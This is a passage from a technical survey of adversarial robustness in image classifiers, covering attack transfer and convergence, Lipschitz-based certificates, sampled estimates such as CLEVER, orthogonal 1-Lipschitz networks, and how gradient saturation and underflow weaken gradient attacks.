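The experiments mainly measure transfer, or how well a perturbation computed on one model fools another. At ε = 16/255, iterated FGSM perturbations computed on ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 on 37.1% of images after two iterations but only 15.5% after twenty. The next table gives the success rates of two momentum attacks, MI-FGSM and the more elaborate MEF, each run for ten iterations with and without the new rule.

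| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B | PiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 59.4% | 36.3% | 12.5% | 23.1% |
| MI-FGSM with decaying steps | 67.2% | 41.3% | 13.4% | 23.3% |
| MEF | 94.9% | 91.2% | 65.3% | 81.1% |
| MEF with decaying steps | 96.4% | 93.4% | 58.7% | 78.8% |

The rule helped on the two convolutional targets but weakened MEF against the two vision transformers. On ResNet-50 itself, MI-FGSM already succeeded on 100% of images, so no improvement was possible.

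Transfer is also an unreliable sign of convergence. AutoAttack succeeded on 99.5% of images on ResNet-50, but its perturbations fooled Inception-v3 only 13.9% of the time, compared with 18.5% for iterated FGSM in the same test. An attack can transfer worse because it fits the first model too closely, even if it has converged. The transfer results therefore support using decaying steps in practice, but they don't confirm that oscillation caused the decline.

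### Measuring convergence at a constrained maximum

The size of the gradient does not show whether an attack has converged. At the maximum in the worked example the gradient is (0, 0.2), because the loss would still rise if the budget allowed the second coordinate to exceed 1. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, instead measure how much the linearised loss could still increase within the perturbation set. For a perturbation δ with gradient g at x + δ, this is

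c = max ⟨δ′ − δ, g⟩ over all allowed δ′ = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩

under the max norm. They call it the first-order stationary condition. In optimisation it is known as the Frank-Wolfe gap. For other norms, the dual norm replaces the ℓ1 norm.

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when no allowed move raises the linearised loss. Wang and colleagues describe two ways this can happen, either with a zero gradient or with δ = ε sign(g). *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) repeats both cases. They can also mix, with some coordinates at their limit and others at zero gradient. At (0.4, 1), for instance, c = 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. At the two points between which PGD alternates, c is 0.375 and 1, and these positive values show that the attack has not settled.

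For a concave loss, the remaining shortfall is at most c. Without concavity, the gap can be zero at a local maximum, a saddle point or even a minimum. In the example with 0.1δ − δ|δ|, the gap is zero at δ = 0.05, although another allowed δ gives a loss almost 0.9 higher.

Chen and colleagues prove that Frank-Wolfe makes the gap small even if the loss is not concave. Without momentum, the argument is short. Let L be the smoothness constant in the ℓ2 norm and D the largest ℓ2 distance between two allowed inputs. An iteration with weight γ raises the loss by at least γc − Lγ²D²/2. If the loss can rise by at most Δ in total, the gaps cannot all stay large, and the best constant γ gives

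smallest gap in T iterations ≤ D√(2LΔ/T).

Momentum makes the constant larger but leaves the rate at 1/√T. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, D² is about 12. With L = 1 and Δ = 1, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only after around 2,400 iterations, while attacks often use 10 or 20.

In practice, the gap is a good indicator of an attack's strength. Wang and colleagues ran ten-step PGD against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and sorted the results by gap into 20 groups, from 0 to 0.1. As the gap shrank, accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly. When they varied the step length used in training, the networks trained on perturbations with gaps closest to zero were the most robust, although the loss distributions were almost identical. Early in training, however, well-converged perturbations did not help. Replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs (passes through the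 data) made the final network more robust.

### When PGD training penalises an operator norm

Repetition can matter even if the network is exactly linear throughout the perturbation set. Suppose the attacker wants to change the logits f as much as possible, so that the loss to maximise is ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_q. On one linear piece of a ReLU network, f(x + δ) − f(x) = Jδ, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the inputs. The highest loss is then ε times the operator norm

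‖J‖_{p,q} = max ‖Jv‖_q over all v with ‖v‖_p = 1.

For p = q = 2 this is the largest singular value of J. The power method is the standard way to compute it. It multiplies a random vector by J and then by the transpose of J, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. A forward and backward pass through the network performs the same two multiplications.

If J is diagonal with entries 3 and 2, and the starting vector has equal entries, ‖Jv‖₂ is 2.55 at the start, 2.86 after one round and 2.97 after two, and it converges to 3. One round doesn't reach the limit because the loss is convex in δ but not linear, so its gradient changes direction as δ changes.

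Roth and colleagues prove that PGD training with this loss is equivalent to adding the power method's estimate of the operator norm to the training objective as a penalty. The equivalence is exact under these conditions:

- The whole perturbation set lies in one linear piece of the network.
- The attack measures the change in the logits by an ℓq norm.
- The step length α tends to infinity, so that after projection only the newest gradient matters.
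- Both p and q are 1, 2 or infinity.

The theorem equates two iterative procedures but does not guarantee that either finds the true operator norm. For some combinations of p and q, including p = ∞ with q = 2, computing that norm is NP-hard. The theorem also does not cover the usual cross-entropy attack with short steps.

Experiments by Roth and colleagues on CIFAR-10 suggest that the connection holds approximately in more ordinary conditions. They trained a network with a penalty on the largest singular value of J at each training input, tuned so that its clean accuracy matched that of a PGD-trained network. The two networks were equally robust. Penalising the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix, which ignores the data, gave little protection. The PGD-trained networks also stayed close to linear across the whole perturbation budget used in training, well beyond a single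 linear piece. Roth and colleagues suggest that FGM training protects poorly against iterative attacks partly because one round of the power method usually estimates the network's most sensitive direction too crudely.

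## What do Lipschitz constants guarantee about every perturbation?

A failed attack does not rule out other perturbations, whereas a Lipschitz constant limits the effect of all of them at once. Under a given norm, the Lipschitz constant of a function h is the smallest L for which

|h(u) − h(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖

for all u and v in the domain. The smoothness constant of the loss applies the same idea to the gradient. Here h is a class score or the gap between two scores.

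### The constant as the largest gradient

A domain is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. On an open convex domain, a differentiable function has the Lipschitz constant

L = sup ‖∇h(u)‖_* over all u in the domain.

To see that L is no larger than this, follow the straight line from v to u:

h(u) − h(v) = ∫₀¹ ⟨∇h(v + t(u − v)), u − v⟩ dt.

The integrand is at most the largest ‖∇h‖_* times ‖u − v‖, by the definition of the dual norm. L is also no smaller than the largest ‖∇h‖_*. Moving a short distance t from any u in the FGM direction for h raises the function by about t‖∇h(u)‖_*, so the ratio of the change in h to the distance moved approaches ‖∇h(u)‖_* as t shrinks. Like the dual norm, L depends on which norm measures the input.

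The first half of the proof needs a convex domain. Suppose the domain consists of the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1.1 to 2, and h is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The gradient is zero everywhere, but the Lipschitz constant is 1/0.1 = 10.

ReLU networks have no gradient at their kinks, but the supremum of the gradient norm over the remaining points still equals the Lipschitz constant. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, prove a general version of this result that also covers functions with several outputs. They warn that software can return a wrong gradient at a kink. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1, but PyTorch returns 2 at x = 0. Almost all choices of network weights avoid this problem.

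### The margin certificate

Suppose a model predicts class c at x. Let m_j be the gap between the score of c and the score of another class j, and let L_j be the Lipschitz constant of that gap. After a perturbation δ, the gap is still at least m_j(x) − L_j‖δ‖. The prediction therefore cannot change if

‖δ‖ < m_j(x) / L_j for every other class j.

This guarantee, called the margin certificate, holds for any attack, including future ones. It guarantees that the prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

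Often the only Lipschitz constant available is a constant L for the whole vector of scores. Under the ℓ2 norm, the gap between two scores then has a constant of at most √2 L, so the certified radius is the smallest gap divided by √2 L. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the factor that replaces √2 under other norms, which is 2 for the max norm and 1 for the ℓ1 norm.

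The linearised distance to class j and the certificate have the same numerator, but the linearised distance divides it by the dual norm of the gap's gradient at x, while the certificate divides it by the largest such norm anywhere. The certificate is therefore never larger than the linearised distance, and the two are equal for linear models.

They can also be far apart. Suppose a one-dimensional input starts at x = 0 and the gap to the only other class is

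m(x) = 1 − 0.5x − 19.5 max(0, x − 0.1).

The slope is −0.5 up to x = 0.1 and −20 beyond it.

| Quantity | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 1/20 | 0.05 |
| True distance to the boundary | 0.1 + 0.95/20 | 0.1475 |
| Attack that tries x = 0.2 | gap there is −1.05 | 0.2 |
| Linearised distance | 1/0.5 | 2 |

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the true distance to the boundary, because it finds a perturbation that works, and a certificate gives a lower bound. In this example, the true distance is between 0.05 and 0.2. The linearised distance is 40 times the certificate and is neither an upper nor a lower bound in general. It overestimates the true distance here, but would underestimate it if the gap levelled off instead of steepening.

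### Local constants

A global Lipschitz constant includes steep slopes that no small perturbation can reach. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) instead uses a local constant L_j, the largest gradient within distance R of x. The certified radius is the smaller of R and m_j(x)/L_j, and the paper chooses R to make this radius as large as possible. In the example, the steep part begins at distance 0.1 from x. Up to there the slope is at most 0.5 in size, so choosing R = 0.1 doubles the certified radius to 0.1.

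Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. Its global constant depends only on the transitions. They also bound the gap between two scores directly rather than bounding each score separately. If both scores rise with slope 10, separate bounds allow the gap to change at a rate of 20, although it doesn't change. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than those from global bounds. They derived formulas for kernel classifiers and for networks with one hidden layer, and noted that the required computation grows rapidly with more layers.

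For networks with smooth activations, a certificate can also combine the gradient at x with a limit on curvature. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, prove one. Let m be the gap, b the dual norm of its gradient at x, and a the largest curvature nearby. A perturbation of size r leaves a gap of at least m − br − ar²/2, which is positive for r below

(−b + √(b² + 2am)) / a.

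With m = 1, b = 1 and a = 2, this radius is 0.62. The first-order local certificate gives a radius of only 0.5 if the gradient norm grows as fast as the curvature limit allows. As the curvature limit approaches zero, the formula approaches the linearised distance m/b.

### Why exact constants are out of reach

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) proves that computing the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two layers of weights. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends this result to every ℓp norm, including the max norm.

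Jordan and Dimakis show that even approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard for the ℓ1 and max norms: no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost linearly with the size of the network's description. Their result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. For three-layer networks, the 2025 work states that approximation within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

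The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an easy upper bound on the network's constant. A linear layer's ℓ2 constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and a ReLU layer's constant is at most 1. The bound is often very loose. Suppose one linear layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has constant 10, so the bound is 100, but together they leave the input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1.

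The product bound is exact only if each layer's most amplified output lines up, after the ReLU, with the direction that the next layer amplifies most. Scaman and Virmaux show that for independent random directions in wide layers, the best possible alignment is about 1/π. If one direction also dominates in every layer, the bound is too large by a factor of about π for each ReLU layer, or nearly 100 for five linear layers with four ReLU layers between them.

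For a ten-layer network trained on two-dimensional data, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants was 19,248, while a grid search estimated the network's true constant at about 17. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the product was 36.2 million. With that constant, a score gap of 10 would certify an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.0000002. A refined method reduced AlexNet's bound to 5.45 million, which is still too large to be useful.

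Jordan and Dimakis measured such errors against exact local Lipschitz constants, which they computed by encoding the forward and backward passes as an integer program. On small networks that separate MNIST 1s from 7s, the product, converted to the max norm, exceeded the exact constant by 213% on average. The exact calculation averaged 69 seconds for networks with only 60 hidden units.

### Estimating the constant by sampling

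CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, estimates the local constant from random samples. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced it for networks too large for exact methods. For each wrong class it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within distance R of x and compute the dual norm of the gap's gradient at each.
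2. Keep the largest value, and repeat the process until there are 500 such maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end point as the estimated constant.
4. Divide the gap at x by this estimate, and cap the result at R.

Extreme value theory motivates the third step. If the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent samples has a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit.

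A true lower bound cannot exceed the distance at which an attack succeeds. Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the distances found by an attack that searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation producing the least likely class. The score exceeded the attack's distance on 25% of images for Inception-v3, and on 4% for each of two other ImageNet networks. They describe the excess on Inception-v3 as fairly small, but scores that exceed the attack's distance are not valid certificates.

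Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds the input to one of many levels before passing it to an ordinary vulnerable network. The output is then constant between jumps, so the gradient at a randomly sampled point is almost surely zero, and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust.

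CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, which excludes a staircase because of its jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very steep ramps. Suppose the ramps occupy one part in 100 million of a single input's range. There is about a 99.5% chance that all 512,000 of CLEVER's samples would miss the ramps, where the slope is 100 million times the average. Numerical rounding can cause the same failure by accident, without any warning to the user.

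Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids softmax saturation, and samples many points around x, which helps it escape small regions with masked gradients. They intended it for evaluators who can inspect the model, and who can therefore keep the rounding step in the forward pass but treat it as the identity when computing gradients.

They tested this on an ImageNet network with two input transformations that mask gradients. With the runner-up class as the target, the average ℓ2 score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with colours reduced to three bits per channel, and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the masking did not inflate the score. The remedy works for a known transformation, but Goodfellow was also concerned about failures that nobody notices.

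Sampling can also fail without masking. On the small MNIST networks, Jordan and Dimakis found that CLEVER underestimated the exact constant by 37% on average. An underestimate of that size makes the resulting radius 59% too large.

### Networks with a constant of 1

Designers can limit a network's Lipschitz constant in advance instead of estimating it after training. If every layer has an ℓ2 constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Most designs use orthogonal weight matrices, whose singular values all equal 1. These matrices preserve the length of every vector, so misalignment between linear layers doesn't loosen the bound.

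Brau and colleagues describe three ways to constrain each weight matrix W to be orthogonal. The first adds a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖², which pushes W towards orthogonality but doesn't make it exactly orthogonal. The second uses a parameterisation that builds an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted numbers. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ. The third changes the optimiser so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

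A ReLU activation that is off removes part of the signal, which makes the network less sensitive than the constant of 1 allows, so the certificate covers smaller perturbations than it could. The GroupSort activation avoids this loss by sorting small groups of values, for example turning (3, 5) into (5, 3), which leaves the vector's length unchanged. Standard attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs because the weights they apply to the input depend on the input itself.

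A Lipschitz constant of 1 certifies only a small radius if the gaps between scores are small. Certifying an ℓ2 radius of ε requires a gap of at least √2 ε, so the training losses for these networks are designed to produce gaps of that size. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary network with a 1-Lipschitz one on a single CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network, a ResNet-56, had a gap of 10.2, but the gap fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24, which requires a gap of only 0.34.

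### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), parameterises orthogonal convolutions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, update orthogonal matrices directly and replace convolutions with length-preserving shifts of the image features. This allowed them to train networks with up to two billion parameters. The table shows the certified accuracy that Hu and colleagues report under the ℓ2 norm. Some networks also trained on images from a generative model.

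| Data set | ℓ2 radius | Generated training images | BRONet | LipNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | No | 70.6% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | Yes | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | Yes | 54.5% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | Yes | 49.1% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | No | 29.0% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | No | 37.6% | 41.2% |

With generated images, BRONet reaches 40.7% on ImageNet, which almost closes the gap. At the much larger ImageNet radius of 1, LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet. But at 108/255 on CIFAR-10 without generated images, a 2022 network called AOL certifies 49.0%, compared with 45.9% for the best LipNeXt model, though AOL's clean accuracy is about ten points lower.

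These radii are small, and ℓ2 certificates offer little protection against large max-norm perturbations. BRONet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.6% to 21.0% under a max-norm attack at 8/255. In the same comparison, networks trained for max-norm certification reached certified accuracies of up to 62.7% at 2/255 and 35.3% at 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the clear state of the art at 8/255.

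The main alternative for ℓ2 certificates is randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added and takes a majority vote. It also relies on a Lipschitz constant. If the noise has standard deviation σ and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, then Φ⁻¹ of each class's vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any original network. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is 0.64. The exact vote shares are unknown and must be estimated from many runs of the network, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

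Lipschitz constraints need not reduce accuracy in principle. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) shows that if the points of two classes are at least c apart, some function with constant 2/c classifies them all correctly and is robust to every perturbation smaller than c/2. The networks of the time fell far short of this because they underfitted their training data. By 2026, underfitting was no longer the only problem. Hu and colleagues found that enlarging LipNeXt further without generated images raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, and they attribute the drop to overfitting on small data sets. On ImageNet, larger networks still improved both.

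A certificate also depends on correct code. The power method approaches a matrix's largest singular value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe exploitable flaws in one widely used certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) addresses such errors with a machine-checked proof that the certifier is correct. Its best MNIST model reached a certified accuracy of 95.4% at a radius of 0.3, which is 0.3 percentage points below the best result without such a proof.

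### What a gradient penalty controls

An approach that needs less computation is to add λ‖g‖_* to the training loss at each training input. Since FGM raises the linearised loss by ε‖g‖_*, a penalty with λ = ε matches FGM training to first order.

The loss gradient can be small even when the scores are very sensitive to the input. For a two-class logistic loss, it equals, up to sign, the probability of the wrong class times the gradient of the difference between the two scores. If that probability is 0.001 and the gradient of the difference has norm 20, the loss gradient has norm only 0.02. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore penalise the gradients of the differences between scores.

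Both penalties act only at the training inputs. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) explains that each linear piece of a ReLU network has its own gradient, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm over all pieces. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a penalty at x = 0 depends on the slope of 0.5 there and not on the slope of 20 that begins 0.1 away. A network can also have a narrow spike between two training inputs that doesn't change its value or gradient at either. A limit on curvature would rule out such a spike, but a ReLU network has no such limit because its gradient can jump from one piece to the next.

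The choice of training method can still limit how much the constant grows. Jordan and Dimakis tracked the exact constant of small networks during training on synthetic data and found that it rose under every method they tried. FGSM training kept it lowest, while ℓ2 weight decay made it larger than training without regularisation did.

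## What happens where the gradient is zero or nearly zero?

The fast gradient method depends on the direction of the gradient, and a zero vector has no direction. If g = 0, all allowed perturbations give the same linearized loss. The ℓ2 step εg/‖g‖₂ becomes zero divided by zero, which most software evaluates as "not a number" in every coordinate. FGSM is still defined because sign(0) = 0, but it returns the input unchanged, so an evaluator who only counts errors will record the input as robust.

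If the gradient is tiny but not zero, normalisation stretches it to a full-length step. For g = (3, −4) × 10⁻¹² the ℓ2 step is ε(0.6, −0.8), exactly as it is for g = (3, −4). This is useful when the direction is right. In a two-class linear model, for instance, the gradient lies along w however small it is. But the smoothness bound guarantees an increase in the loss only for ε below 2‖g‖_*/L, and that limit shrinks with the gradient. Very small entries may also be nothing but rounding error, and FGSM moves those coordinates by the full ε too. (Some training methods set the smallest entries to zero.)

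Programmers usually avoid the division by zero by adding a small constant κ to the denominator:

δ = εg / (‖g‖₂ + κ).

Dividing by ‖g‖₂ + κ gives a zero perturbation at g = 0 instead of an error, but it also shortens every other step. With κ = 10⁻⁸, a gradient of norm 10⁻⁴ still produces 99.99% of the full length, but a gradient of norm 10⁻⁸ produces half of it and one of norm 10⁻¹⁰ about 1%. The attack is therefore weakest on the inputs the model classifies most confidently, because their loss gradients are the smallest. Dividing by the larger of ‖g‖₂ and κ keeps the full step length for gradients with norm above κ but shortens the steps for smaller ones in much the same way.

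Neither version gives a direction when the computed gradient is zero. How to find one depends on whether the true gradient is zero, the loss has saturated, or the computer has rounded the gradient to zero.

### Stationary points and virtual adversarial training

Some attack objectives have a gradient of exactly zero at the clean input. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's outputs at x and at x + δ:

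D(δ) = Σ p_k(x) log(p_k(x) / p_k(x + δ)), summed over the classes k.

D is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so δ = 0 is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, nevertheless use D to train classifiers. They penalise the largest divergence within an ℓ2 budget of ε, which requires no true labels, so the training data can include unlabelled examples. They find the perturbation as follows:

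1. Approximate D to second order as D(δ) ≈ ½δᵀHδ, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives at δ = 0.
2. The best perturbation is then εu, where u is the unit eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue λ₁. It gives a divergence of about ½ε²λ₁.
3. To find u, apply the power method to H, repeatedly replacing a random unit vector v with Hv/‖Hv‖₂.
4. To avoid computing H, which has 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image, use the fact that Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes along v. Since the gradient at zero is zero, Hv ≈ ∇D(ξv)/ξ for a small ξ.
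5. The division by ξ cancels when v is rescaled, so each round is v ← ∇D(ξv)/‖∇D(ξv)‖₂. After the last round, the perturbation is εv.

With one round, this is an ordinary ℓ2 gradient step on D, except that the gradient is computed at a point a tiny random distance from x.

Miyato and colleagues found that using more than one round brought no substantial improvement. The form of H helps explain why. For a softmax classifier, H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where J is the Jacobian of the logits. The matrix in brackets has rank K − 1, where K is the number of classes, so on CIFAR-10 D curves in at most 9 of 3,072 independent directions. A single multiplication by H removes the random vector's components in the remaining directions.

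With two classes, only one direction remains, so one round finds it exactly, except for its sign. In the earlier linear model with w = (2, −1) and a score of 0.5, a budget of 0.1 moves the score up or down by 0.22, depending on the random start. The second-order approximation gives a divergence of 0.0059 either way, but the actual divergence is 0.0058 if the score rises and 0.0060 if it falls towards the boundary. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) therefore evaluates both signs and keeps the better one.

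The choice of ξ also matters. Miyato and colleagues used 10⁻⁶, which typically shifts each value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2 × 10⁻⁸. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, single-precision arithmetic rounds away about 90% of these shifts for values above 0.5.

On MNIST with all labels available, virtual adversarial training reduced the error rate on clean test images from 1.11% to 0.64%. Training on ordinary ℓ2 gradient steps reached 0.71%, and training on random perturbations reached 0.84%. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, a small network had an error rate of 14.87% with virtual adversarial training and 18.56% with random perturbations. Miyato and colleagues suggest that random perturbations help less because they penalise the sum of H's eigenvalues instead of the largest one. These results measure accuracy on clean images and are little evidence of resistance to attack. The method first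 appeared in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), and *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) still uses the same derivation to classify radio signals.

The same trick can improve the starting point of an iterative attack. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) applied one round of it to the ordinary loss, subtracting the gradient at x because it is not zero for this loss. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 network trained with excessive weight decay. With the computation of five PGD iterations, the attack reduced accuracy to 4.82%, compared with 7.11% from a random start.

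### How the cross-entropy loss saturates

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum over the wrong classes:

g = Σ p_k ∇(z_k − z_y), summed over k ≠ y.

Let m be the margin, z_y minus the highest other logit. Every wrong class has p_k ≤ e^(−m), and there are K − 1 of them, so

‖g‖_* ≤ (K − 1) e^(−m) G,

where G is the largest dual norm of any ∇(z_k − z_y). Each extra unit of margin divides this bound by 2.72. With ten classes and a margin of 20, the gradient is at most 0.00000002 times G.

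A large margin does not make a model robust. Multiplying the last layer of a network by 10 increases a margin of 4 to 40 and reduces the probability of the runner-up class from about 0.018 to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. This does not change any prediction or any distance to a class boundary.

Saturation stops FGM only because computers store numbers with limited precision. In exact arithmetic with two classes, normalising the gradient would cancel the factor by which saturation shrinks it. With more classes, a larger logit scale would only shift the gradient's weight towards the runner-up class.

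A targeted attack saturates near its end rather than at the start. When the model is confident in the true class y, the loss for a target class t has a gradient close to ∇(z_y − z_t), at full strength, but this gradient approaches zero as the model becomes confident in t. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a limit on how far cross-entropy attacks can go, and points out that taking the sign does not help once the gradient's entries are too small to store. By then the attack has already succeeded, so the limit matters only to an attacker who wants the model to give the wrong answer with very high confidence.

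### Underflow and rounding

A positive number too small for the computer's number format underflows, meaning it becomes exactly zero. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, calculate that e^(−m) underflows at a margin m of about 16.6 in half precision, 103.3 in single precision and 744.4 in double precision. Beyond that margin, the computed cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero and the attack does nothing.

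Rounding can spoil the direction much earlier. Suppose there are two classes and the software computes the gradient in the equivalent form

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + p_k ∇z_k.

At a margin of 20, p_y is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which single precision rounds to 1. This makes the true-class term in the gradient zero but leaves the other class's term. If ∇z_y = (2, 1) and ∇z_k = (1, −1), the correct gradient is a positive multiple of (−1, −2), and FGSM narrows the gap between the logits by 3ε. The computed gradient is instead a positive multiple of (1, −1), so FGSM moves the first coordinate the wrong way and narrows the gap by only ε.

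*Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Brendel and Bethge, 2017) reports a severe case of underflow. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) had proposed protecting networks by training their hidden units to saturate, so that a sigmoid unit, for example, outputs almost exactly 0 or 1. Brendel and Bethge trained three-layer networks this way and reproduced the apparent robustness to FGSM. In the saturated sigmoid network, however, more than 98% of gradient elements were exactly zero, and the others were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. Every element was zero for 97.9% of the images, so FGSM left those images unchanged. It succeeded on 62% of the remaining images.

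Brendel and Bethge then reduced the network's gain (the factor that multiplies a unit's input), computed the FGSM perturbation from this modified network, and gave the perturbed image to the original network. A sigmoid unit with an input of 40 has a slope of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which the computer may round to zero. If the gain is ten times smaller, the input becomes 4, the output is still 0.98, and the slope is 0.018. In the saturated ReLU network, the softmax had saturated, so they scaled down the last layer instead.

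| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under FGSM with stable gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98% | 2.5% | not tested |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary | 98.7% | 0.2% | not tested |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not rule out differences between their networks and those of Nayebi and Ganguli.

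### Zero loss in ordinary networks

The problem also occurs in networks without unusual defences. Lee and Chandrakasan examined networks trained without explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, and found that many of the images on which FGSM failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸. Their best remedy was to attack these images again, targeting the second most likely class. The loss for that class is large, so its gradient is too. The table gives accuracy at ε = 4/255 under the max norm.

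| Data and network | FGSM | FGSM with remedy | PGD | PGD with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network with batch normalisation | 28.66% | 9.93% | 6.26% | 0.10% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 21.90% | 11.34% | 0.02% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers), WideResNet | 49.74% | 45.46% | 4.06% | 3.73% |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet | 19.78% | 3.36% | 2.02% | 0.40% |

Some of the improvement in FGSM may come from a second attempt rather than better gradients. Lee and Chandrakasan gave plain PGD extra random starts so that both versions had the same number of attempts. They could not do the same for FGSM, which is deterministic and gains nothing from repetition, so the remedy gave it an extra direction to try. Their comparison of training with and without weight decay supports the explanation more directly. On another small CIFAR-10 network, the remedy lowered accuracy under FGSM by 8.71 percentage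 points without weight decay but by only 4.48 points with it, as one would expect if large weights inflate the margins.

### Losses that avoid saturation

The simplest fix is to multiply the logits by a factor c below 1 before computing the cross-entropy. This moves the probabilities away from 0 and 1 without changing the predictions. Croce and Hein tried this on Neural Level Sets, a CIFAR-10 defence, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack. Without rescaling, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant of up to 1,000 gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a defence whose weakness was hard to detect without rescaling, and notes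 that the evaluator has to search for a good factor. If c is too small, all classes become almost equally probable, and the attack gives as much weight to classes it is unlikely to reach as to promising ones.

Carlini and Wagner noticed the vanishing gradient earlier, and *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) credits them with replacing the cross-entropy for this reason. Their margin loss is the highest wrong logit minus z_y. It is positive exactly when the model is wrong, and it involves no exponentials, so its gradient does not shrink as the margin grows. It still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that a defender could in principle exploit this by rescaling them to an extreme degree.

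They proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to remove that dependence:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

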